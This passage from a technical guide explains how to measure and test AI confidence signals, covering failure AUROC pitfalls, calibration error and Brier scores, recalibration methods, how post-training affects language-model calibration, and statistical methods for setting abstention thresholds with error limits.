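Larger networks had smaller gaps as well. But excess AURC tends to fall as accuracy rises, so some of that improvement may come from fewer errors rather than better ranking. The same may be true of averaging networks, since that also changes the answers. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the five parts interact, so a tester can't always trace a gap to one cause. Their main experiments use images and artificial data. They also weight all errors equally, which doesn't suit an insurance assistant or a drug-dose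 checker.

### When failure AUROC misleads

Failure AUROC isn't calculated from accuracy, but it depends on which errors a model makes. Suppose system D is system C with a new fault that makes another 100 of its 1,000 outputs wrong and gives all 100 the lowest confidence. If those outputs were typical of C's right ones, the original 100 failures still have an AUROC of 0.8 against the remaining right outputs. The new failures have an AUROC of 1, because every right output ranks above them. The average is 0.9, so D scores higher than C in the table.

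D's signal is no better at finding the original failures, and D gives more wrong answers. Jaeger and colleagues warn about this effect, in which a method harms the model and then gets credit for detecting the easy errors it added. Ashukha and colleagues conclude that researchers can't directly compare these AUROCs between models, because each model's errors create a different detection problem.

Reporting accuracy beside AUROC would show D's drop from 90% to 80%, but not whether its AUROC rose because the signal improved or because the failures became easier to detect. A tester could check by calculating each model's AUROC on only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. C and D would then both score 0.8. This check leaves out the questions that only one model got right, and two very different models may share too few failures for a useful estimate.

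The same difficulty arises when training changes what a model can do. Yang and colleagues' label-only training of Qwen3-4B also cut its performance on science questions to 21% of the starting level, while its predictions increasingly matched its original abilities. Its macro F1 was 0.31 when tested against its new abilities, compared with 0.42 before training. Using labels based on its original abilities could have made this decline look like an improvement.

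AUROC is easier to compare between models when the labels don't depend on the model. For example, two models can be tested on separating the same ordinary images from the same unusual ones. This fairly compares how well they recognise unusual inputs, but not how well they detect failures.

### What to report

A report on a signal should give the number of outputs and failures, the accuracy, the failure AUROC and the full risk-coverage curve. It should also give the selective error rate at several coverage levels chosen in advance, including the one the product needs, which is at least 80% for the insurance assistant. AUGRC is useful when a buyer is choosing between complete systems. If the report includes AURC, it should explain how the tester handled ties and where the curve starts.

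If a tester rescales confidence separately in several parts of the data, the same score can mean different things in each part. The Pap smear study reports AURC for each part and then averages the results, because combining all the outputs into one curve can give a noticeably different value.

Every estimate should come with a confidence interval, which is commonly calculated with the bootstrap. A program draws outputs at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until it has a new set of the original size. It recalculates the measure for thousands of these sets and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of results. If several questions concern the same policy document, the program should draw whole documents, keeping all the outputs for each document together.

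The width of the interval depends largely on the size of the smaller group, whether that is failures or right outputs. With 20 failures and hundreds of right outputs, an AUROC of 0.8 is typically uncertain by roughly 0.1 in either direction. Right outputs were the smaller group in *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), which tested four error detectors on two small language models that answered only 12 and 5 of 200 trivia questions correctly. The 95% intervals for AUROC were between 0.13 and 0.36 wide, and no detector was clearly the best for either model. A comparison of word overlap, which takes little compute, had the highest score on one of them.

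Two signals may differ in quality even if their confidence intervals overlap. If both score the same outputs, a tester should calculate the difference in their performance in each bootstrap sample and report an interval for that difference. Difficult outputs affect both signals, so this interval is often narrower than the separate ones suggest. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses such paired tests to compare models on the same items.

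That study also reports the share of errors made with a confidence of 0.9 or more. If a product warns only when confidence is low, these errors are the most likely to reach users without a warning. A tester should list them and have people recheck the labels, since some may be wrong, as with the photographs in CIFAR-10.

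## Testing whether stated confidence matches how often the system is right

Failure AUROC and the other ranking measures can't show whether the stated probabilities are correct. Their correctness matters when an insurer uses the cost of an error to set a 90% threshold, or when a customer reads "95% sure" and decides whether to check.

Confidence is calibrated if, for every value c that the system states,

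P(right | confidence = c) = c

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues use an equivalent definition in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). They score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and call a model calibrated if the average of score minus confidence is zero among all answers with the same confidence. The definition applies to a model together with a set of questions, so a model can be calibrated on trivia and overconfident on mathematics.

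### A reliability diagram and its average gap

Few systems give enough answers at each exact confidence value, so testers usually group answers with similar confidence into bins. In this invented example, a system gives 200 answers at four confidence levels.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 50 | 25 | 50% | 12 points too high |
| 68% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 12 points too low |
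| 92% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 12 points too high |
| 98% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 8 points too high |

A reliability diagram groups answers by stated confidence and plots the share of correct answers in each group against that confidence. Points for calibrated groups lie on the diagonal, and points for overconfident groups lie below it. In this example, three points are below the diagonal and one is above.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, ignoring its direction and weighting each bin by its number of answers. If bin b contains n_b of the N answers,

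ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |average confidence in b − share right in b|

With one bin per level, the example gives (0.12 + 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.08)/4 = 0.11.

### How bins and sample size change the result

Suppose the tester uses bins ten points wide instead. The answers at 62% and 68% now share a bin with an average confidence of 65%, and 65 of its 100 answers are right. The two errors cancel, so the bin's gap is zero. The other bin has an average confidence of 95% and is right 85% of the time. ECE falls from 0.11 to 0.05 although the answers haven't changed. Merging bins never raises ECE, so wide bins can hide errors.

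Narrow bins have the opposite problem because chance alone produces gaps. If a bin has n answers and a true success rate of p, a perfectly calibrated system will show an average gap of about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The next table gives the resulting ECE for such a system when its answers all have confidence close to 80% and are split equally between the bins.

| | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
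| 200 answers | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 answers | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| 20,000 answers | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

An ECE of 0.10 from 200 answers in 20 bins is not evidence of miscalibration. The ECEs of two systems are comparable only if the tester used the same bins and similar numbers of answers for both.

A debiased estimate subtracts the part of the gap expected from chance. This is easiest with squared gaps, because chance adds p(1 − p)/n to each one on average. The tester estimates that amount as r(1 − r)/(n − 1), where r is the observed share right, and subtracts it from each bin's squared gap, then averages the results and takes the square root. For the four groups above, this lowers the root-mean-square calibration error from 0.111 to 0.095. Debiasing doesn't detect errors that cancel out inside a wide bin.

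A smoothed estimate avoids bin boundaries. It replaces each answer's error with a weighted average of the errors of answers with similar confidence, giving the nearest ones the most weight, and then averages the absolute values of the results. Changing an answer's confidence from 69.9% to 70.1% can move it into a different bin, but barely affects the smoothed estimate. The evaluator still has to choose how wide a range of confidence to average over, which involves the same trade-off as choosing a bin width.

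To test whether a gap could be due to chance, a tester can simulate a calibrated system. A program marks each answer as right with a probability equal to its stated confidence, calculates ECE, and repeats this thousands of times. In the example, the simulated values average about 0.04, and fewer than one in 1,000 reach the observed 0.11, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With enough data, a system with a gap of only half a percentage point will fail this test, so the tester should also report the size of the error.

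### Confidence on open mathematical conjectures

A small test can reveal a very large gap between stated confidence and accuracy. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unproven conjectures in geometric analysis, each of which it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. The model stated a probability for each conjecture and then tried to solve them. The researchers excluded eight that had already been solved and five that were badly worded, which left 87.

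| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model's stated probabilities add up to about 54 solutions, but it found nine. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513. If the probabilities had been correct and the outcomes independent, the chance of nine or fewer solutions would have been about 1 in 10^24. Some problems shared a proof strategy, so the outcomes weren't fully independent, but that dependence can hardly explain a shortfall of 45.

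The way the list was made probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because keeping only problems rated at 50% or more favours those whose chances the model overestimated. The gap might be smaller on problems chosen by a mathematician.

### What the Brier score adds

If system B states 90% for every output, its ECE is zero even though its warnings are random. The Brier score gives credit for separating failures from right answers as well as for calibration. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better:

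Brier = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Here p_i is the confidence in answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If every answer in group g has the same confidence p_g, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (n_g/N)(p_g − r_g)²

resolution = Σ (n_g/N)(r_g − r)²

uncertainty = r(1 − r)

The fraction of answers that are right is r_g in group g and r overall. Despite its name, the reliability term measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution is higher when accuracy differs more between groups. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, and equals the score of a system that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence.

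Systems A and B each attach a warning to some of their outputs. In A, 97.6% of the outputs without a warning are right, compared with 46.7% of those with one. In B, 90% are right whether or not they have a warning. In the first two rows of the table below, the stated confidence for each group equals the percentage of its outputs that are right. In the third row, A's stated confidence is 99% for outputs without a warning and 80% for those with one.

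| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, true rates | 0 | 0.033 | 0.090 | 0.057 |
| B, true rates | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| A, stating 99% and 80% | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.090 | 0.074 |

The overconfident version of A has an ECE of about 0.06 and B has an ECE of zero, so choosing by ECE would favour B, whose warnings are no better than random. Both versions of A have a better Brier score than B.

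Applying the same formulas to the five bands of conjectures gives a reliability of 0.267, a resolution of 0.010 and an uncertainty of 0.093. These combine to a score of 0.350. Khaitan and colleagues report 0.351, and the difference comes from variation within the bands. Correcting the probabilities would remove the reliability term, which is most of the score. But the corrected probabilities would score only 0.010 better than stating 10% for every problem, and with nine successes in five bands, chance alone would produce a resolution of about 0.004. The failure AUROC of 0.714 suggests that the probabilities are more informative than this, but it rests on the same nine successes.

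### Recalibrating the confidence

Recalibration converts each stated confidence into a corrected one. The tester fits the conversion on one set of labelled answers and evaluates it on another. There are three common methods.

Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a positive number T, chosen to make the observed outcomes as likely as possible. For a single confidence c, this means dividing the log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)), by T. With T = 2, a confidence of 95% becomes 81% and 80% becomes 67%. A confidence above 50% stays above 50% whatever the value of T. So temperature scaling couldn't correct the forecasts for the conjectures, which were all at least 50% although the success rate was about 10%.

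Logistic recalibration multiplies each forecast's log-odds by a number a and adds a number b, which can shift every probability up or down. With a = 1 and b = −2.8, the average forecast falls to about 10%. A forecast of 52.5% becomes 6%, and one of 82.5% becomes 22%. These values of a and b are based on the outcomes of the same 87 forecasts they are meant to correct, so they might do worse on new problems.

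Isotonic recalibration fits a series of steps that never fall, without assuming a particular curve. Among the conjectures, the top band had a lower success rate than the one below it, so the method would merge the two and assign 3/9, or 33%, to every forecast of 80% or more. This flexibility requires more data because a few unusual answers can determine a whole step.

Any strictly increasing conversion preserves the ranking, including temperature scaling of a single confidence and logistic recalibration with a positive slope. Isotonic recalibration can create ties but never reverses the order of two outputs. These methods can therefore correct the probabilities without making the signal better at finding failures. Logistic recalibration could change A's 99% and 80% to the true rates of 97.6% and 46.7%, cutting its Brier score from 0.074 to 0.057. If B also stated 99% and 80%, the best correction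 would change both to 90%, because B is right 90% of the time at either level.

Numerical estimates need a different check. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) studies models that locate points in images, such as the corners of a runway. The method predicts a region of likely positions around each point and uses separate data to correct the region's size. Regions set to a 95% level should then contain the true position about 95% of the time. The paper separately tests whether larger regions go with larger errors, because regions can be the right size on average without being larger for the worst estimates.

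A correction may also not carry over to new subject matter, so *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tests recalibrated language models both on questions like those used to fit the correction and on questions from other fields.

### Calibration near the threshold

ECE averages over all confidence levels, but a warning depends mostly on the levels near its threshold. Suppose an insurer sets the penalty for an error at L = 9, so the system should answer only when it is at least 90% confident. The system produces 1,000 answers.

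| Stated confidence | Answers | Share right | Decision at a 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 800 | 98% | Answer |
| 91% | 100 | 71% | Answer |
| 60% | 100 | 80% | Withhold |

ECE is only 0.04, and the average confidence equals the overall accuracy of 93.5%. But each answer in the middle row has an expected score of 0.71 − 0.29 × 9 = −1.9, so giving those answers lowers the insurer's total score by 190 points compared with withholding them. The calibration error in the bottom row is as large but does no harm, since the system should withhold those answers whether their chance of being right is 60% or 80%.

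Recent models can be overconfident when they report high confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. Its average confidence on those answers was about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9 (L = 9), a system that trusted this confidence would answer almost everything and lose about 0.8 points per answer. Claude Fable 5's confidence varied more. It was close to calibrated in the "clean" version of the test and mildly overconfident in the "buried" one.

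To check calibration near a 90% threshold, a tester can compare stated confidence with accuracy on answers given with 85% to 95% confidence. With 100 such answers, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy extends about 6 points either side, and with 900 it narrows to about 2 points. Labelling extra answers from this range doesn't bias the comparison as long as the tester picks them at random. The conjecture study had only one forecast of 90% or more, so it provides almost no evidence about calibration near this threshold.

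### Measurements on recent models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for an answer and a probability. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, word-for-word recall of books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. A volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute for each. The last column shows the Brier score each would get by always stating its own average accuracy, calculated as r(1 − r).

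| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Brier from always stating average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

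ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but accuracy affects it too. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same score for different reasons. Gemini made fewer errors, while the confidence from Opus improved more on a constant forecast. A smoothed calibration error separates the two models more clearly than ECE does, at 0.059 for Opus and 0.115 for Gemini.

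The researchers also compare each model with a score of 0.1875, which a guesser would get by picking one of four options at random and always stating 25% confidence. Five models did worse than this. But a perfectly calibrated model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% would also do worse, scoring 0.21. It is fairer to compare each model with the score it would get by always stating its own average accuracy. Two of the five, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, beat that score, and Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly matched it.

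Calibration also varied by type of question. The stronger models often stated 25% confidence on the unknowable questions but guessed right more often than that, while Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial reasoning and book quotations. A different mix of questions would therefore change the overall results, and 200 questions are too few to reliably distinguish models that differ only slightly.

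Calibration error can also be low because the model almost always fails the task. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) asked models to prove 398 results in theoretical computer science and state their confidence that an automated checker would accept each proof. It reports root-mean-square calibration error, as Scale Labs does for Humanity's Last Exam.

| Model | Proofs accepted | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
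| GPT-5.6 Sol, three reasoning settings | 12.1–18.1% | 4.3–11.7% |
| GPT-5.5, two settings | 10.1–10.8% | 17.3–19.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, three settings | 1.8–2.3% | 1.7–2.5% |

Opus 4.8 had the lowest calibration error, but it could have achieved the same error by stating about 2% confidence for every proof. *TCSAlgBench* therefore warns that this result doesn't show the model could identify its few accepted proofs.

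### How post-training changes calibration

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then post-train it to be a useful assistant, using example answers, human preferences or rewards for correct solutions. Several studies have found that post-training makes the model's confidence less reliable.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 0.131. Putting the questions in the usual chat format raised ECE by another 0.027. Qwen3-4B's ECE rose from 0.043 to 0.242 in total, while its accuracy rose from 68% to 73%. The paper describes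 its ECE as covering all four options, so these values aren't directly comparable with those from studies that use only the chosen answer.

The same models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True) and 18 for a stated percentage. Presenting the model's answer as if the user had supplied it can therefore reduce overconfidence. But the researchers tested all four answer options, three-quarters of which were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have helped. The benefit may be smaller for the answers a model actually gives, which are right more often.

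Nakkiran and colleagues propose a reason why base models start out well calibrated. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on answers that mean Paris, but is right only 60% of the time in such cases. Lowering that probability would improve its predictions of text, so training should remove the error if the model can easily learn the adjustment. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvement is left, but they assume that real training gets close to this point. Training that rewards preferred or correct answers doesn't create the same pressure to correct such errors.

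Researchers ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters to test whether confidence matched accuracy. For each question, they sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the confidence. Base models that answered directly were nearly all well calibrated, whatever their size, while many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, training on example answers worsened calibration only slightly, but further training on preferences made it much worse. Step-by-step reasoning also disrupted calibration in base models, which became underconfident on mathematics. Their most common answer was usually right even when it made up a modest share of the samples.

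Training on example answers can also worsen calibration. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026), training on the Alpaca example set raised the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.253 to 0.476, but raised that of Mistral-7B only from 0.089 to 0.099. Label smoothing, which sets the training target for each correct token slightly below 100%, reduced Llama's ECE to 0.151 or lower.

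Training a model with rewards for correct solutions can produce a misleading improvement. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics and averaged the results over five benchmarks.

| Signal | | Accuracy | ECE | Gap in overconfident bins | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
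| | After | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Verbal confidence | Before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| | After | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

ECE fell for both signals, partly because the model's accuracy moved closer to its already high confidence. But both signals became worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, and verbal confidence was only slightly better than chance after training. For token probability, the gap between confidence and accuracy also widened in the overconfident bins. A developer who checked only ECE would have concluded that training improved both signals.

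Ma and colleagues then tried to correct the confidence scores after the fact with a small classifier that used the token probabilities. It reduced the gap in overconfident bins to 0.222, but failure AUROC fell to 0.575. Unlike a strictly increasing conversion, such a classifier can change how answers rank by confidence, so a tester has to measure ranking again afterwards.

Training the confidence separately worked better. The researchers gave the model one reward for its solution and another for stating a confidence close to its success rate over eight attempts, adjusted for whether that answer was right. ECE fell to 0.128 with accuracy at 60.8%. An existing method that combined both goals in one reward reached a similar ECE of 0.139 but a lower accuracy of 56.5%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) likewise reports that accuracy and calibration can improve together when developers train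 for both.

The studies of post-training used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and their results vary by model and method. Post-training doesn't always leave a model badly calibrated, since Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 are post-trained and had an ECE of about 0.07 on *ConfidenceBench*. Because post-training can change accuracy, calibration and ranking in different directions, a designer should measure all three again for each new model version and refit any recalibration.

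## Setting the threshold and proving an error limit

Costs can suggest a threshold if the model's confidence is calibrated, but the insurer also needs evidence that at most 1% of unmarked answers are wrong. A test on labelled outputs can provide it in four steps:

1. Choose the error limit, a confidence level for the test (often 95%) and a list of candidate thresholds.
2. At each candidate, count the unmarked outputs and the failures among them, and calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. Use only the calibration data, meaning the saved outputs reserved for setting the threshold.
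3. Among the candidates that pass, select the one that leaves the most outputs unmarked.
4. Check that threshold on the final test data, which nobody has used until then.

### The exact binomial bound

System A's 850 unmarked outputs contain 20 failures, or 2.4%, but another 850 might contain 14 or 28. The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, allows for this. If k of n unmarked outputs are failures, the bound is the value of b that solves

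Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^{n−j} = δ

The left side is the probability of finding k or fewer failures if the true error rate is b. δ is the accepted risk that the bound is too low, which is 5% for a 95% confidence level. For system A, b is 3.4%, so the test supports a limit of 3.5% but not 3%.

If the test finds no failures, the equation becomes (1 − b)^n = δ, and b is about 3/n at 95% confidence. Each failure raises the number of outputs needed to prove the same limit.

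| Failures found | Unmarked outputs needed to show 1% | Unmarked outputs needed to show 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |
| 5 | 1,049 | about 10,510 |
| 10 | 1,693 | about 16,960 |

Even a good system can easily fail the smallest test, which allows no failures in 299 outputs. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the insurer's limit, would pass only 22% of the time. The same system would pass about 77% of the time on a test of 1,693 outputs that allows up to ten failures.

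Some methods use Hoeffding's bound, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate. It also works for partial errors scored between 0 and 1, but it is much looser when failures are rare. It gives an error limit of 6.6% for system A, and would need about 15,000 failure-free outputs to show a limit of 1%.

Both bounds assume that the outputs are independent and drawn at random. They can be too low if many questions concern the same policy. A sample that deliberately includes more suspected failures needs a bound that accounts for the sampling weights.

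### Testing several thresholds on the same data

A threshold whose true error rate is just above the limit has up to a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. Testing many such thresholds raises the chance that at least one passes, to as much as 64% with 20 independent tests. Thresholds tested on the same data share many outputs, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, each gets a δ of 0.25%. System A's bound then rises from 3.4% to 4.2%, and proving a 1% error limit takes 597 outputs without a failure instead of 299.

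*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) reduces the number of tests using a method called selection with guaranteed risk. The method sorts the calibration outputs by confidence and tests the middle output's confidence as the threshold. If the bound is below the limit, the search moves to a looser threshold, and otherwise to a stricter one. With 5,000 outputs this takes 13 steps, so the method divides δ by 13 instead of 5,000.

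They tested the method on a classifier that was wrong on about 6.5% of the photographs in CIFAR-10. With a 1% error limit and 99.9% confidence, the classifier answered 78.6% of the reserved test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. With a 5% limit, it answered 96.0% and was wrong on 4.9% of those. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the same method to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

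The proof treats each tested threshold as fixed, although the search chooses every threshold after the first using earlier results from the same data. The search can also end on a threshold whose bound is above the limit. A designer should therefore check the final bound against the limit and test the threshold on data not used in the search.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a more general approach. For each candidate, the tester calculates the probability of finding as few failures as were observed, or fewer, if the true error rate were exactly at the limit. The candidate passes if this probability is small enough. When outputs are either right or wrong, this is equivalent to checking whether the exact binomial bound is below the limit.

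Learn then Test can use the Bonferroni correction or fixed-sequence testing. In fixed-sequence testing, the tester orders the thresholds in advance, usually from strict to loose, tests each one at the full δ and stops at the first failure. This needs no correction, because an unsafe threshold can pass only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most δ.

Suppose the insurer has 4,000 calibration answers and five candidate thresholds.

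| Threshold | Unmarked answers | Failures | Bound at 95% | Bound with Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2,000 | 9 | 0.78% | 0.94% |
| 95% | 2,700 | 17 | 0.94% | 1.08% |
| 90% | 3,300 | 23 | 0.99% | 1.11% |
| 85% | 3,600 | 28 | 1.06% | 1.19% |
| 80% | 3,900 | 28 | 0.98% | 1.10% |

Fixed-sequence testing passes the first three thresholds, stops at 85% and selects 90%. Coverage is then 82.5%, which meets the insurer's minimum of 80%. With the Bonferroni correction, only the 98% threshold passes, and coverage is 50%. The 80% threshold has an error bound below the limit, but selecting it would break the guarantee because the sequence has already stopped.

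The sequence shouldn't start with a threshold that is too strict. Any threshold that leaves fewer than 299 answers unmarked will fail a 1% limit even with no errors, so starting there would stop the test immediately. The designer can use the data for fitting the signal to find a sensible starting point.

The final check in step 4 tests only one threshold, so it needs no correction, but it needs enough data. If the true error rate is 0.7%, a check on 3,300 unmarked answers has slightly better than an even chance of showing that the rate is below 1%. Raising that chance to 80% takes roughly 6,000 answers. If the check fails and the designer tries another threshold on the same data, those data no longer count as untouched.

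### A confidence-interval method for language models

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies these ideas to language models in a method called CIC. The model answers a set of calibration questions, and each answer gets an uncertainty score and is marked right or wrong. CIC then calculates a Hoeffding or exact binomial bound at each candidate threshold. It selects the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the bound below the limit, or reports that the limit is unattainable if no threshold can.

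Dong and Shinnou's theorem doesn't cover their algorithm as printed. The theorem requires a list of K thresholds fixed in advance, with δ divided by K, but the algorithm uses every calibration score as a candidate, tests each at the full δ and keeps going after a failure. They justify the full δ by citing fixed-sequence testing, but that method must stop at the first failure. In the insurer's example, their algorithm could select the 80% threshold. A developer can fix this by testing thresholds from a list set beforehand and stopping at the first failure.

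The paper's stated assumption is exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration and future cases wouldn't change their joint probabilities. But its proof uses the stronger assumption that the cases are independent.

Dong and Shinnou tested seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on two question sets, the multiple-choice CommonsenseQA and the open-ended TriviaQA. They scored uncertainty using semantic entropy from ten sampled answers, and randomly split the questions into calibration and test halves 100 times. These are some of the results with the exact binomial bound.

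| Model and questions | Error rate without abstention | Limit | Splits with no passing threshold | Coverage | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, TriviaQA | 8.8% | 5% | 0 | 62% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, TriviaQA | 16.3% | 5% | 34 | 24% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, TriviaQA | 16.3% | 10% | 0 | 52% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 27.1% | 5% | 0 | 39% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 27.1% | 10% | 0 | 61% | 9.0% |
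| Vicuna-13B, CommonsenseQA | 34.7% | 5% | 86 | 4% | 5.5% |

The choice of bound made a large difference. At a 5% limit on TriviaQA, Hoeffding's bound yielded no threshold in any split for six of the seven models, but the exact bound yielded one in every split for four of them.

Most of the average error rates are below the limit, but the guarantee is about how often a selected threshold's error rate exceeds the limit, which an average doesn't show. Qwen2.5-14B's error rate averaged 4.0% across splits, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, so some splits probably exceeded 5%. Part of that spread comes from chance in the test half. The paper doesn't give the share of splits above the limit or the δ it used, so readers can't compare the two.

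In the 14 splits where a threshold passed for Vicuna-13B, the average error rate was 5.5%, above the limit. A method with 95% confidence may select an unsafe threshold in up to 5 of every 100 calibrations, including those that select nothing. If only 14 of the 100 produce a threshold, more than a third of those thresholds could be unsafe. For the same reason, a designer should be suspicious of a threshold that passes only after many attempts with different models or signals.

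### Limiting the silent failure rate on average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, use a different rule for errors that, like silent failures, can only become rarer as the threshold gets stricter. If k of n calibration outputs are silent failures, the rule selects the loosest threshold at which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit. With 1,000 outputs and a limit of 2%, it allows up to 19 silent failures. System A has 20, so its threshold is slightly too loose.

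Adding 1 to the numerator counts the next, unseen output as a failure. The selected threshold is therefore at least as strict as the loosest one that would meet the limit on all 1,001 outputs. Under exchangeability, the new output is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so at that loosest threshold it has at most a 2% chance of being a silent failure, and a stricter threshold can't raise that chance.

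This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a threshold chosen from one set may still produce an error rate above the limit. When the researchers used the rule to keep a program from missing more than 10% of tumour pixels, it missed an average of 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many splits must have exceeded 10%, although some of the variation comes from the test images. For a 2% limit, an exact binomial test of one threshold at 95% confidence would allow only 12 silent failures in 1,000 outputs, whereas the rule allows 19. A designer who needs assurance about the one threshold they will release should use the stricter test.

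The last step of the argument fails for the selective error rate, which can rise when a stricter threshold removes correct answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when an error rate can either rise or fall as the threshold gets stricter, the error under their rule can exceed the limit by almost any amount.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the approach to this case. Angelopoulos assigns a loss of 0 to each unmarked right answer, 1 to each unmarked failure and α to each warning. The average loss is at most α exactly when the selective error rate is at most α. But a stricter threshold can add a warning to a right answer, raising its loss from 0 to α, so the average loss can rise.

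*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a common fix for non-monotone losses, which is to replace each loss with the highest value it takes at the current threshold or any stricter one. This doesn't work for the selective error rate, because every right answer would get a loss of α even when unmarked. No threshold could then pass, so the system would warn on everything.

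Angelopoulos instead lowers the target by a correction that depends on how much the results change when the tester adds or removes one calibration output. With 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a 10% limit, a correction of only 0.6 percentage points brought the selective error rate from slightly above the limit to slightly below it. However, he estimated the correction by resampling the calibration data, and no one has yet proved that this estimate is large enough.

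*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a constructed example in which a related rule, selecting the loosest threshold that passes, exceeds its limit. With 25 calibration outputs and a 20% limit, the rule gives an average selective error rate of 20.8%. The paper's own method starts from a threshold that separate data have shown to be safe, then loosens it by a limited number of steps.

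That method can be very cautious. With a 20% error limit on CommonsenseQA, it let Qwen2.5-32B answer 77.5% of questions, even though the model got only 16% wrong when it answered nearly all of them. Two versions of Learn then Test achieved higher coverage than the new method in 51 of 60 comparisons. Since Learn then Test also gives a guarantee about the selected threshold, not just an average, it is the better starting point for limiting the selective error rate.

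### Single answers, subgroups and new data

None of these methods shows that a particular answer has at most a 1% chance of being wrong. In the insurer's example, 0.7% of all unmarked answers at the 90% threshold are wrong, but the rate is 1.1% (8 of 700) among those with confidence between 95% and 98%. Even within that range, an answer about an unusual exclusion may be much more likely to be wrong than one about a renewal date.

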